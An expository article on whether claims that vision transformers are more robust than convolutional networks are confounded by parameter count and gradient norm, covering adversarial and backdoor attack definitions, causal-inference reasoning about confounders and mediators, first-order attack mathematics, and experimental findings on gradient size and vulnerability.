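# Parameter count and gradient norm as confounders in comparisons of neural network robustness

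## What is being compared when one architecture is called more robust than another?

Researchers who reported that vision transformers resist attack better than convolutional networks commonly compared ViT-B, a transformer with about 86 million learned weights, with ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 25 million. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that the two networks also differed in their training data, the number of passes through it, and the random alterations of the training images, so it was unclear whether the transformer's design contributed to the result.

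A neural network's robustness is how well its answers stay correct when someone interferes with its inputs or training. Its architecture is the layout of its layers and operations, as distinct from its size, training and learned weights. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, layer after layer. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and, at each layer, computes how much each patch should draw on every other patch. Knowing whether one of these architectures withstands attack better would help anyone choosing a network for a system that other people will try to break.

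Two other properties can produce the same ranking. Parameter count is the number of learned weights, and gradient norm is roughly how steeply a network's output or error changes when its input changes. Parameter count fits the term "confounder" fairly well, but calling gradient norm a confounder requires an argument.

### Attacks on the input and attacks on the training

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it, often so slightly that a person sees no difference. Given an image x, the attacker looks for an alteration δ that makes the network's answer wrong and whose size, ‖δ‖, stays within a perturbation budget ε. Size is measured by a norm, a rule that turns thousands of small changes into a single number. Under the maximum norm (ℓ∞), no single colour value may change by more than ε. Under the Euclidean norm (ℓ2), the square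 root of the summed squared changes may not exceed ε. A standard budget for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is 4/255 in the maximum norm. Image files usually store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so this budget lets the attacker move each value up or down by at most four levels.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and a stated budget. Experimenters run the attack and count the images on which it fails. Because they cannot try every permitted δ, the result is an upper bound on the share of images that the network would classify correctly under all of them, and a stronger attack could lower the measured figure. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that raises the network's loss (its numerical error) and brings it back within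 the budget after each nudge. AutoAttack, a stricter standard, combines two variants of PGD with two other attacks, one of which uses no gradients.

The result of a robustness comparison can depend on the perturbation budget. Bai and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a ResNet-50 and a transformer of similar size, both trained in the ordinary way. At a budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one colour level, the transformer had 22.1% accuracy and the ResNet-50 had 17.8%. At 4/255, both had zero. To keep some accuracy at that budget, a network generally needs adversarial training, which is training on inputs perturbed to raise the loss. The optimiser looks for weights θ that minimise the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where L is the loss, y is the correct label for input x, and the maximum is taken over every perturbation δ within the budget.

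In a backdoor attack, the damage happens earlier, when the attacker plants a behaviour in the network, often by poisoning its training data. The behaviour appears when an input contains a trigger. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) collects twenty such attacks in a common code base. In BadNets, the most basic of them, the attacker stamps a small patch on some training images and relabels them with a target class. The trained network then tends to put patched images in that class whatever they show. Another attack, Blended, mixes a faint pattern into the whole picture. Some attackers leave every label correct, and some control the training process as well as the data.

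The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. Wu and colleagues used five rates between 0.1% and 10%, or 50 to 5,000 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 small training images. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the network assigns to the target class. Their benchmark also reports "robust accuracy", the share of triggered images that the network assigns to their true class. The term has a different meaning in the adversarial literature. Robust accuracy and the attack success rate need not add up to 100%, since the network may assign a triggered image to a third class.

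An adversarial attacker changes the input at test time and leaves the trained network alone, whereas a backdoor attacker changes what the network learns. A backdoor attack also alters the test image, by adding a trigger patch, but the patch works because poisoned training data taught the network to associate it with the target class. "More robust" therefore refers to how a trained network behaves on inputs very close to each test image in the adversarial case, and to how readily the network learns a rule from a few poisoned examples in the backdoor case. An architecture could do well on one and badly on the other.

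### What comes along with an architecture

An attack can only be run on a trained network, not on an architecture alone. To produce one, researchers choose a size, an image resolution and a training recipe (the optimiser, its schedule, the data augmentation and other training choices), then train the network from a random initialisation. The robust accuracy in a results table depends on all of these as well as the architecture.

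Size is the easiest difference to see. A transformer does not need 86 million weights. DeiT-S, a smaller transformer of the same general design, has about 22 million, and Bai and colleagues paired it with ResNet-50 in their own tests. Parameter count matters because it tracks, though only roughly, a network's capacity, the range of functions it can fit. Two networks with 25 million weights each may differ a good deal in what they can represent if only one reuses its weights at every position in the image.

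Researchers customarily train different architectures with different recipes. In their basic setup, Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with momentum SGD, a simple and long-established optimiser, and without strong augmentation. They trained DeiT-S with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, and with three strong kinds of augmentation, without which it overfits. Giving both networks the same recipe is not necessarily fair either. When they tried adversarial training on ResNet-50 with AdamW, training collapsed. A recipe that suits one architecture may work very badly for another, and a comparison under that recipe would then mostly measure the bad fit.

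Image resolution changes the attack because it determines how many values the attacker can change. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, while a 224×224 one has 150,528. Under the maximum norm, the attacker can change every value by the full ε.

Robust accuracy also depends on clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. The attack budget always allows leaving an image unchanged, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. This upper limit can differ a lot between architectures. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, the four architectures that Wu and colleagues trained reached clean accuracies from 44.94% (VGG19-BN, an older convolutional design) to 76.98% (ViT-B/16). A VGG19-BN that resisted every adversarial attack would still have lower robust accuracy than a ViT-B/16 whose accuracy fell by thirty percentage points under attack.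 On CIFAR-10, the same four architectures had clean accuracies between 92.09% and 96.56%, so the limit hardly matters there.

A researcher sets a network's size, training recipe and input resolution before training starts, whereas its clean accuracy and gradient norm are results of training.

### Two quantities called "gradient norm"

A gradient is a list of derivatives, and its norm is the length of that list taken as a vector. "Gradient norm" can refer to either of two gradients. The input gradient holds the derivatives of the loss, or of an output score, with respect to the input. It has one entry for each colour value in the image and describes how the loss or score would change if the image changed while the weights stayed fixed. The parameter gradient holds the derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and the optimiser uses it to train the network. For ResNet-50 and a 224×224-pixel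 image, the input gradient has 150,528 entries and the parameter gradient has about 25 million.

The smallest possible network makes the difference exact. Give it a weight vector w, let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the loss be log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), the logistic loss. Put s = 1/(1 + exp(y w·x)), a number between 0 and 1 that comes close to 0 when the network is confidently right. Differentiating gives:

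- norm of the input gradient = s‖w‖
- norm of the parameter gradient = s‖x‖

The two quantities are not interchangeable, because one depends on how large the weights are and the other on how large the input values are. But both contain the factor s, so both shrink on examples that the network classifies with confidence, and they may well rise and fall together in an experiment.

The "gradient norms" that Wu and colleagues plot over the course of backdoor training are norms of parameter gradients, which relate to how strongly the poisoned examples affect the weights. In work on adversarial examples, the term usually refers to the input gradient, because PGD uses that gradient to perturb the input.

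The input gradient can be either the loss gradient, which is the derivative of the loss, or the margin gradient, which is the derivative of the logit margin. The logit margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the toy network, the quantity that corresponds to the margin is y w·x, and the norm of its gradient is ‖w‖, with no factor s. A confident network can therefore have a tiny loss gradient and a large margin gradient at the same image, so a report of "small gradients" is ambiguous unless it specifies which gradient was measured.

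Two quantities related to the gradient appear in the same literature. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs. The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change over a region, whereas a gradient describes a single point.

### Confounder, mediator or artefact

A small causal diagram helps here. It has five labels: architecture, parameter count, input gradient, robustness, and measured robust accuracy. An arrow from one label to another means that the first affects the second. Parameter count and input gradient each have an arrow to robustness, at least as hypotheses. Architecture also has one, for whatever effect it has by other means. The last arrow goes from robustness to measured robust accuracy, since the measurement is supposed to reflect robustness.

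A confounder is a factor that differs between the compared groups, affects the outcome, and is not an effect of the thing under test. Parameter count becomes one through the researcher's choice of model, which we can add to the diagram as a sixth label with arrows to both architecture and parameter count. Someone who downloads ViT-B gets both the transformer layout and the 86 million weights. Architecture and robustness can then be correlated through the path architecture ← choice of model → parameter count → robustness, even if the layout has no effect. Statisticians call this a backdoor path, which is unrelated to backdoor attacks. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) covers a diagram of this shape. Parameter count does not cause the architecture, but it counts as a confounder because holding it fixed blocks the path.

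An experimenter can usually hold parameter count fixed, because width and depth are settings. But replacing a fully connected layer with a convolution removes weights, since a convolution reuses the same few at every position, and if nobody widens the network to compensate, the loss of weights is an effect of the change in architecture. Whether that spoils the comparison depends on whether the researcher is asking about convolution at equal size or convolution as people ordinarily use it. Matching parameter counts also leaves some differences in capacity. *On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) proposes the name "surrogate confounder" for a variable that helps to reduce bias without eliminating it, and parameter count, as a stand-in for capacity, looks like one.

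A mediator is a factor through which the thing under test produces its effect. In the chain architecture → input gradient → robustness, the input gradient is the mediator. If attention layers made a network's output flatter around each image, and this flatness made the network harder to attack, small gradients would be how the architecture makes the network robust. It would then be odd to give the architecture less credit because of them.

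A measurement artefact changes the robustness score without changing the network's actual robustness. The diagram shows it as an arrow directly from input gradient to measured robust accuracy. PGD uses the input gradient to choose the direction of its attack. If that gradient is too small or too erratic to give a useful direction, the attack fails even though adversarial examples exist within the budget. This failure, called gradient masking, makes a network look more robust than it is. Gradient norm may have more than one of these roles in a single experiment.

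Gradient norm does not qualify as a confounder to adjust for under VanderWeele and Shpitser's definition, which admits only variables settled before the exposure (here, the architecture) or, in a more general version, variables that the exposure does not affect. A trained network's input gradients exist only after training, and the architecture helps shape them. Gradient norm could count as a confounder on a looser definition, which requires only that it differ between networks and be associated with robustness, as it may well be.

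*Causal Inference* explains that the choice of what to adjust for depends on which variable affects which, not on timing alone. A variable that arises after the treatment can be a good one to adjust for if the treatment does not affect it. Someone could therefore argue that gradient norm is part of the confounding, but they would have to show that the gap in gradients came from something other than the architecture, such as heavier augmentation that only one of the networks received. Even then, the obvious thing to equalise would be the augmentation.

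If architecture does affect the gradient, comparing only networks with equal gradient norms blocks the part of architecture's effect on robustness that passes through the gradient. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) classes a mediator as a bad control for this reason when the researcher wants the total effect. Adjusting for the mediator can be right when the researcher wants the direct effect, the part that bypasses the gradient. But "no more robust at equal gradient norm" is a much narrower finding than "no more robust".

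Conditioning on a variable that the treatment affects can also bias a comparison, even when treatment is randomly assigned. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, describe a hypothetical trial of a civics class meant to raise voter turnout. An analyst compares only the students who report low political interest afterwards. Those who took the class and still have little interest come disproportionately from the poorest families, and were already the least likely to vote. The low-interest students who did not take the class are a more typical mix. The class can therefore appear to reduce turnout even if it does not. Montgomery and colleagues show that such bias can go in any direction and be of any size. They also found this kind of conditioning in 35 of the 75 articles with experiments that three leading political science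 journals published between 2012 and 2014.

The same problem can arise when comparing networks. Suppose that regularisation during training, meaning any technique that discourages overfitting, lowers the gradient norm and also improves robustness in some other way. In an invented example, architecture B has a gradient norm of 8 without regularisation. Switching to architecture A lowers the norm by 3, and each unit of regularisation lowers it by 2. Robust accuracy starts at 60% and falls by 4 points for each unit of gradient norm, while each unit of regularisation directly adds 6 points. Without regularisation, A scores 40% and B scores 28%, and the 12-point difference comes entirely from A's lower gradient norm.

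Matching on gradient norm pairs an A network without regularisation, which has a norm of 5, with a B network that needs 1.5 units of regularisation to reach the same norm and then scores 49%. A scores nine points lower in this comparison, although its total effect is plus twelve points and its direct effect is zero. An analyst who also adjusted for regularisation would recover the zero direct effect, provided that gradients also varied for other reasons, but real training runs contain influences that nobody records.

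*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) states that a comparison at equal values of a post-treatment variable generally has no causal interpretation unless the treatment leaves that variable unchanged. For gradient norm, this would mean that a network would have had the same norm under either architecture. The same condition applies to clean accuracy. Bai and colleagues' main pair had nearly equal clean accuracy, at 76.8% and 76.9%. This removes the problem of unequal ceilings, but it also means that their comparison holds fixed a variable that architecture can affect.

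Which variable to adjust for depends on the question. *The curse of dimensionality*, a paper on risk factors for childhood diarrhoea in western Kenya, explains that if one exposure confounds the effect of a second, then the second mediates the effect of the first, so each effect needs its own model. Architecture can affect both gradient norm and robustness, so a researcher testing whether large input gradients make networks easier to attack has to hold architecture fixed. A researcher comparing how well different architectures resist attack has to let the gradient norm vary.

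## Why would larger input gradients make a network easier to attack?

For small enough changes to an image, a network's loss changes almost linearly, and the input gradient is the slope. A larger gradient should therefore let an attacker raise the loss further with a change of the same size.

### How the loss responds to a small perturbation

Let g be the loss gradient at image x. It has one entry gᵢ for each of the image's d colour values, and d is the input dimension. Let δᵢ be the attacker's change to the i-th value. For small changes,

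L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

The maximum norm caps each δᵢ separately, so the attacker can maximise each term gᵢδᵢ on its own by raising the colour value by ε where gᵢ is positive and lowering it by ε where gᵢ is negative. Each term then equals ε|gᵢ|, and the loss rises by about ε‖g‖₁, where the ℓ1 norm ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, explains that the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, applies this perturbation.

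The Euclidean norm limits the combined size of the changes to all the colour values, so a large change to one leaves less room for changes to the rest. The attacker does best by changing each value in proportion to its gradient entry, which raises the loss by about ε‖g‖₂. For an image with only two values, a gradient of (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, the loss rises by about 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7 under the maximum norm and 0.1 × √(9 + 16) = 0.5 under the Euclidean norm.

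Both results are ε times the dual norm of the gradient. The dual norm of g is the largest value that the sum g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d can reach when δ has size at most 1 in the original norm. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that an attack limited in the ℓp norm corresponds to the ℓq norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. A per-pixel limit, which is a limit in the maximum norm, therefore corresponds to the ℓ1 norm. Studies that report Euclidean (ℓ2) gradient norms beside maximum-norm attacks measure a slightly different quantity. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms were almost exactly proportional among networks that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained on images of a single size, so the mismatch did little harm there, but the ratio changed with image size.

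The same formula explains why random noise of the same size usually has little effect. If the signs of the δᵢ are random, most of the terms cancel and the loss typically changes by only ε‖g‖₂. If every entry of g has the same magnitude a, random signs change the loss by about εa√d, while the attacker's signs change it by εad. For a 224×224 colour image, d = 150,528, so the attacker changes the loss about 388 times as much as random noise does.

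### From the margin to the smallest successful perturbation

A higher loss need not mean a wrong answer. To find out when the class changes, we can repeat the calculation with the logit margin m, which is positive as long as the network is right. Let h be the margin gradient. Within a per-pixel budget ε, the attacker can lower the margin to about m − ε‖h‖₁. Setting this to zero gives the smallest budget that changes the class:

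ε* ≈ m / ‖h‖₁

Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, the margin is 2, and the ℓ1 norm of the margin gradient is 400. The critical budget is then 2/400 = 0.005, a little over one colour level. The standard ImageNet budget of 4/255, about 0.0157, is about three times what the attacker needs. No single colour value has to matter much, because a norm of 400 spread over 150,528 values averages less than 0.003 each. To resist attacks at 4/255, the network would need either a gradient norm below about 127 or, at the same gradient norm, a margin above 6.3.

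With more than two classes, the runner-up is not always the easiest target. A class that trails by 2 with a gradient norm of 200 requires a perturbation of size 0.01, while a class that trails by 3 with a norm of 600 requires only 0.005. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, therefore take the smallest ratio of margin to gradient norm over all the wrong classes, using Euclidean norms throughout. They also show that this estimate is never less than the logit margin divided by the product of √2 and the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The Jacobian norm is convenient because one number covers every pair of classes, but it also includes the gradients of classes that an attacker would have no reason to target.

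Comparing gradient norms alone can mislead, because how easy a network is to attack also depends on its margin. To first order, a network with half the gradient norm and half the margin of another is equally easy to attack. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant scales both quantities without changing any classification. Architectures with different typical margins are therefore better compared by the ratio of margin to gradient norm at each image.

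### Why gradients grow with image size

So far the gradient has been a given. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* contains a theorem about how large it should be in a network that nobody has trained yet. The theorem covers fully connected and convolutional networks, and more generally feedforward networks whose units add up weighted inputs and apply a ReLU, the function that passes positive values and turns negative ones into zero. It assumes that:

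- each ReLU is active half the time, whatever the weights are;
- every path through the network crosses each layer at most once;
- each weight has mean zero and variance 2/n, where n is the number of connections entering its unit (a standard scheme known as He initialisation);
- weights in different layers are independent, and weights entering or leaving the same unit are uncorrelated;
- every input value reaches the output through the same pattern of paths, which is true of convolutional networks except near the image's edges.

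The proof starts from the derivative of one logit with respect to one colour value. By the chain rule, this derivative is a sum over the paths from that value to the logit on which every ReLU is active. Each path contributes the product of its weights.

Squaring the sum and averaging over the random weights leaves only the squared contribution of each path, because the products of two different paths average to zero. Each unit on a path multiplies that path's average squared contribution by 2/n, the variance of the weight, and by 1/2, the probability that the ReLU is active, for a combined factor of 1/n.

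We can add up these products over all the paths by treating them as probabilities. Suppose a random walk starts at the logit and moves backwards, choosing at random one of the n incoming connections at each unit. The probability that it follows a particular path is the product of that path's 1/n factors. The walk must end at one of the d colour values, and by the symmetry assumption it is equally likely to end at any of them. The products for all the paths from a single colour value therefore add up to 1/d.

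The mean squared derivative is 1/d, so a typical derivative has size 1/√d. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of d such derivatives, so it grows like d × 1/√d = √d. The loss gradient is a weighted combination of logit gradients, with weights that come from the softmax probabilities, and it grows at the same rate.

A wider layer creates more paths, but He initialisation shrinks the weights on each path by just enough to compensate. At initialisation, the growth of the gradient therefore depends on the input dimension, not on the parameter count or layout of an ordinary ReLU network, including its depth and width. Smaller initial weights would shrink the gradient, but in a deep network they would also shrink the signal until training became impossible.

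Moving from 32×32 to 224×224 colour images multiplies the number of input values by 49 and the predicted ℓ1 norm by 7. An attack with the same per-pixel budget then raises the loss seven times as much, and the critical budget falls by the same factor if margins stay the same. In the earlier example, a 32×32 network with a margin of 2 would have a gradient norm of about 57 and a critical budget of 0.035. This is more than twice 4/255, so the attack that easily succeeded on the larger image would fail on the smaller one.

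The effect remains under a Euclidean budget. At initialisation, the Euclidean norm of a logit's gradient does not grow with d, but the budget must grow like √d to allow the same average change per colour value. The product of the two therefore grows as before.

### What happens after training

Training breaks the assumptions, since trained weights are neither random nor independent. To test whether the prediction still held, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the 32×32 images of CIFAR-10 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks at each size. The networks all had the same number of parameters and nearly the same structure, with filters spread out to cover the same part of the picture at each resolution.

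After ordinary training, the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient on test images still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability grew with it. Clean accuracy and parameter count were the same at all four sizes, so neither can account for the difference in vulnerability.

Copying pixels adds no information to an image and need not make a classifier easier to attack. A network that first averaged each block of copied pixels would recover the original 32×32 image, and a per-pixel perturbation of at most ε would stay within ε. Ordinary training did not produce this solution, but adversarial training came close. As adversarial training became stronger, the gradient grew less steeply with image size, until the dependence disappeared at about the point where clean accuracy began to fall. The trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was then much the same at every image size.

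The same researchers also shrank about 80,000 high-resolution ImageNet photographs in 12 broad classes, instead of enlarging small images. Vulnerability depended on image size in essentially the same way, but the trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability no longer stayed the same across sizes. Adversarial training balanced the two much better on the original large images than on the shrunken versions. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) also shrank high-resolution images and tested a wider range of architectures, including some built or trained for robustness. The distortion an attacker needed for a given success rate fell consistently as resolution rose.

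Researchers disagree about the cause of this pattern. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attribute it to the classifier, while others attribute it to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, in which most points of a large, smoothly spread class lie close to its boundary. If geometry were the only cause, no architecture could avoid the pattern. But Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the volume occupied by real image classes shrinks exponentially as resolution rises, which violates the smooth spread that most of the geometric proofs assume. They leave open how much of the effect comes from the data and how much from the networks. The copied-pixel experiment suggests that the classifier is the cause, at least for that artificial kind of enlargement, because a simple averaging step would have undone the enlargement.

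In the CIFAR-10 experiments, gradient norms fell on the training images during training but rose on the test images, and the gap widened with image size. Measuring on training images would therefore understate the gradients an attacker can exploit on new images. On the largest images, the average test loss began to rise after roughly 40 to 50 passes through the data, although test accuracy was still improving, and vulnerability rose with the loss. Two networks can therefore differ in gradient norm because one trained for longer. Training length was one of the differences that Bai and colleagues found in published comparisons of transformers with convolutional networks.

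### What this leaves for architecture

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that vulnerability "does not depend on network topology", but their theorem covers only untrained networks and gives only a rate of growth with image size. If the conclusion held for trained networks in general, a claim that one layout resists attack better than another would look doubtful, and the first thing to check would be whether both networks had received images of the same size. However, the theorem does not rule out a constant-factor difference in gradient size between two trained architectures at the same resolution. If margins were equal, halving the gradient would double the critical budget, which could easily decide a ranking.

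The theorem also does not cover the comparison that started the argument about transformers. ResNet-50 has residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and violate the assumption about weight variance. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expect their reasoning to extend to such networks but did not prove it. Vision transformers also have residual connections, and their attention layers compute the weights between patches from the image itself, so these weights are not fixed random numbers even before training.

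An average-pooling layer replaces each small block of n values with its mean, so it uses fixed weights of 1/n where He initialisation would give weights of typical size √(2/n). In an extension of the theorem, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that each layer that averages 2×2 blocks halves the input gradient at initialisation. They then trained 20 networks of each of three designs on CIFAR-10, shrinking the internal grids by average pooling, by max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each block) or by skipping positions. All three designs had very similar clean accuracy, but the average-pooling networks were the hardest to attack. Neither kind of pooling has trainable weights, so parameter count cannot explain the difference in robustness between the average-pooling and max-pooling networks.

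In this experiment, the gradient appears to be a mediator, meaning that the change of layout makes the network harder to attack by lowering the gradient. But the gain was smaller than the theory predicted, because the gradients of the average-pooling networks grew about tenfold during training. An architectural advantage at initialisation can therefore shrink considerably during training. Two layouts that start with equal gradients may also diverge under the same training.

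### Where the straight-line estimate fails

The ratio of margin to gradient assumes that the slope at the image stays the same all the way to the decision boundary. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that this is nearly true for a class of untrained convolutional networks. Their networks have a single output whose sign gives the class, and the proof combines three facts that hold with high probability:

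- the output at the image is at most some constant a in absolute value;
- the Euclidean norm of its gradient there is at least some constant C;
- within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The slope is therefore at least 2C/3 anywhere within that distance. Following the gradient for a length of 2a/C changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. For typical inputs, the distance is of the order of ‖x‖/√d, a small fraction of the image's norm when d is large. Earlier proofs had established the same order of distance for fully connected networks, so this measure does not distinguish the two designs at initialisation either. Daniely and Mehalel's proof requires a fixed number of layers, widths that do not grow much from layer to layer, and smooth activation functions. The last condition rules out ReLU, but they conjecture that a similar proof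 would work for it.

The straight-line estimate isn't guaranteed to be accurate for a trained network, because the gradient may change quickly around an image. *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026), a paper on feature selection, shows that if the gradient changes by at most K for each unit of Euclidean distance, the estimate for a perturbation r is wrong by at most K‖r‖₂²/2. This limit grows with the square of the perturbation's size, while the first-order effect grows only in proportion to it.

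In the worked example, changing all 150,528 values by 0.005 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 1.94. With K = 0.1, the true margin after the step is within 0.19 of the predicted zero. At the full budget of 4/255, the predicted margin is about −4.3 and the possible error is 1.9, so the class certainly changes. With K = 0.5, no step of any size along the gradient's signs is guaranteed to change the class. The attack may still work, because curvature sometimes makes the margin lower than predicted.

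Jakubovitz and Giryes measured how much the slope changes on the way to the boundary in a network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The average Jacobian norm was 0.14 on the original images and 0.188 on images altered by DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation. After adversarial training, the two figures were 0.141 and 0.143. Comparing gradients only on clean images would therefore have shown practically no difference between the ordinary network and the adversarially trained one.

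*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) reports that adversarial training makes the loss much less curved around the data. Penalising curvature directly gave robustness on a par with adversarial training. An architecture could therefore resist attacks because of low curvature rather than small gradients. Extreme curvature can also distort measurements of robustness through gradient masking, as *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) points out.

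A ReLU network is exactly linear within each region of input space where the same units are active, so the first-order formula has no error there. The gradient jumps at the border between two regions, and the smooth error limit above does not apply. Suppose the margin starts at 2 and falls by 1 per unit of distance for the first 0.5 units, then by 10 per unit. The ratio at the starting point predicts a critical distance of 2, but the margin reaches zero at 0.65. Second derivatives at the starting point are zero, so they cannot be used to detect this error.

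A larger budget makes these problems worse because a longer path crosses more borders. In the image-size experiments, gradient norm and vulnerability agreed closely at a budget of 0.08% of the colour range, about a fifth of one colour level. The usual ImageNet budget is about twenty times as large.

### Why a Lipschitz constant or a layer norm is not a substitute

An estimate of robustness based on the slope at the image becomes a guarantee if we use the steepest slope within the attacker's budget instead. Hein and Andriushchenko proved a bound of this kind, which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues restate. For each wrong class, the bound takes the difference between the correct logit and that class's logit, and divides it by the largest gradient norm of that difference within the budget. No perturbation within the budget can change the class if it is smaller than the lowest of these ratios. The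 steepest slope over a region, called the local Lipschitz constant, is much harder to compute than the gradient at one point because it requires a search over the whole region.

A global Lipschitz constant covers every possible input, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes how to turn it into a guarantee. If K is the global Euclidean constant of the network's vector of logits, the difference between two logits changes by at most √2·K per unit of distance. When the largest logit exceeds the next largest by m, no perturbation shorter than m/(√2·K) changes the class. The guarantee is valid but often too weak to be useful, because K depends on the steepest place in the whole input space, which may be far from any image.

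Computing the global constant of a large network exactly is also impractical, so people often fall back on the product of the layer norms. A layer's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in its input, and ReLU never stretches anything. For a plain stack of such layers the four quantities line up:

gradient norm at x ≤ local Lipschitz constant around x ≤ global Lipschitz constant ≤ product of layer norms

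A small value on the right forces everything to its left to be small. But *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (Liang and Huang, 2020) shows with two constructions that a large value there implies nothing about the gradient at an actual image.

The product of the layers' norms can be much larger than the network's Lipschitz constant, because layers can cancel each other. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two values by 1,000 and the second by zero, and the next layer multiplies the first by zero and the second by 1,000. Each layer has a norm of 1,000, so the product of the norms is a million, but the output is always zero and the network's Lipschitz constant is therefore zero.

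The other construction separates the global Lipschitz constant from the local ones. Suppose that images of different classes always lie more than 2ε apart. Some network then classifies every image correctly under every perturbation within ε. Liang and Huang also require the network to give different outputs on two blocks of input space that nearly touch each other but lie far from any image. The closer the blocks are, the steeper the network must be between them, so its global constant can be arbitrarily large while its robust accuracy stays at 100%.

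Liang and Huang also tried shrinking the norms of the layers in four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, using four regularisation methods, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 1/255. At the strongest setting in their main comparison, robust accuracy fell in all sixteen combinations of network and method. For ResNet-18, it fell from 37.0% to between 20.0% and 35.2%, depending on the method. Milder settings raised robust accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others, and one raised ResNet-18's to 43.2%. At a budget of 4/255, all of these networks had essentially no robust accuracy. When they trained the same four architectures adversarially, the networks were far more robust than the ordinary ones, but the norms of their layers were as large or larger.

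The product of layer norms is also a poor measure for comparing architectures, because it would mostly rank them by depth. It has one factor per layer, so if each layer had a norm of 1.5, the product would be about 130 for a plain stack of 12 layers and more than 600 million for a stack of 50.

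## What do experiments show about gradient size and vulnerability?

In *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018) trained dozens of small networks and found that some were much easier to attack than others, although their hyperparameters (the settings a researcher chooses before training) hardly differed. They suspected that the size of the Jacobian was responsible and called it a "significant confounding factor". They advised measuring it before attributing a change in robustness to a change in hyperparameters, but they did not compare architectures.

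To test the suspicion, they trained LeNets, small convolutional networks, on the MNIST handwritten digits. An extra term in the training loss pushed the Euclidean norm of the true-class output's gradient towards a chosen target. For each target they trained eight networks with different random seeds, then attacked them with the iterative gradient sign method, which is similar to PGD. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the range from black to white. It succeeded more often on networks with larger gradient norms. The success rate counted only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack, so lower clean accuracy could not inflate it.

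### Setting the gradient instead of measuring it

An experiment that sets the gradient norm is stronger evidence than a correlation among already trained networks, where another factor, such as longer training, may raise both the norm and vulnerability. Adam and colleagues set the norm themselves and kept the architecture, parameter count and dataset the same, so none of these can explain the trend.

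Besides the gradient norm, the extra loss term may have changed the margins, the curvature of the loss or the direction of the gradient, and any of these could account for part of the effect. The iterative attack is another weakness, because it relies on the gradient. In a separate test in the same paper, it succeeded on only 43.4% of images against an undefended LeNet, while the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful change and has no fixed budget, succeeded on 99.0%. The two figures are not directly comparable, but the iterative attack may have missed adversarial examples within its budget, and may have missed more on networks with small gradients.

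Ordinary training choices can also change the gradient norm substantially. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, trained a modernised LeNet on MNIST with several kinds of regularisation and measured the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the logits. It averaged 32.9 without regularisation, 21.5 with dropout (which switches off random units during training), 4.6 with weight decay (which penalises large weights) and 1.1 with a direct penalty on the Jacobian. Clean accuracy stayed between 98.6% and 99.2%. Two networks with the same layout, the same number of weights and nearly the same accuracy can therefore differ thirtyfold in gradient norm. If a researcher trained one architecture with weight decay and another without it, that choice alone could produce a large gap in gradient norm.

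A smaller gradient norm does not always put the decision boundary further away. Hoffman and colleagues plotted cross-sections of the input space around test images. Weight decay cut the norm to a seventh and made the boundaries smoother, but did not necessarily move them away from the image. The Jacobian penalty did move them away, and it made the networks significantly more robust to both random and adversarial changes. Weight decay may shrink the logits along with their gradients, which would leave the ratio of margin to gradient, and so the distance to the boundary, roughly unchanged.

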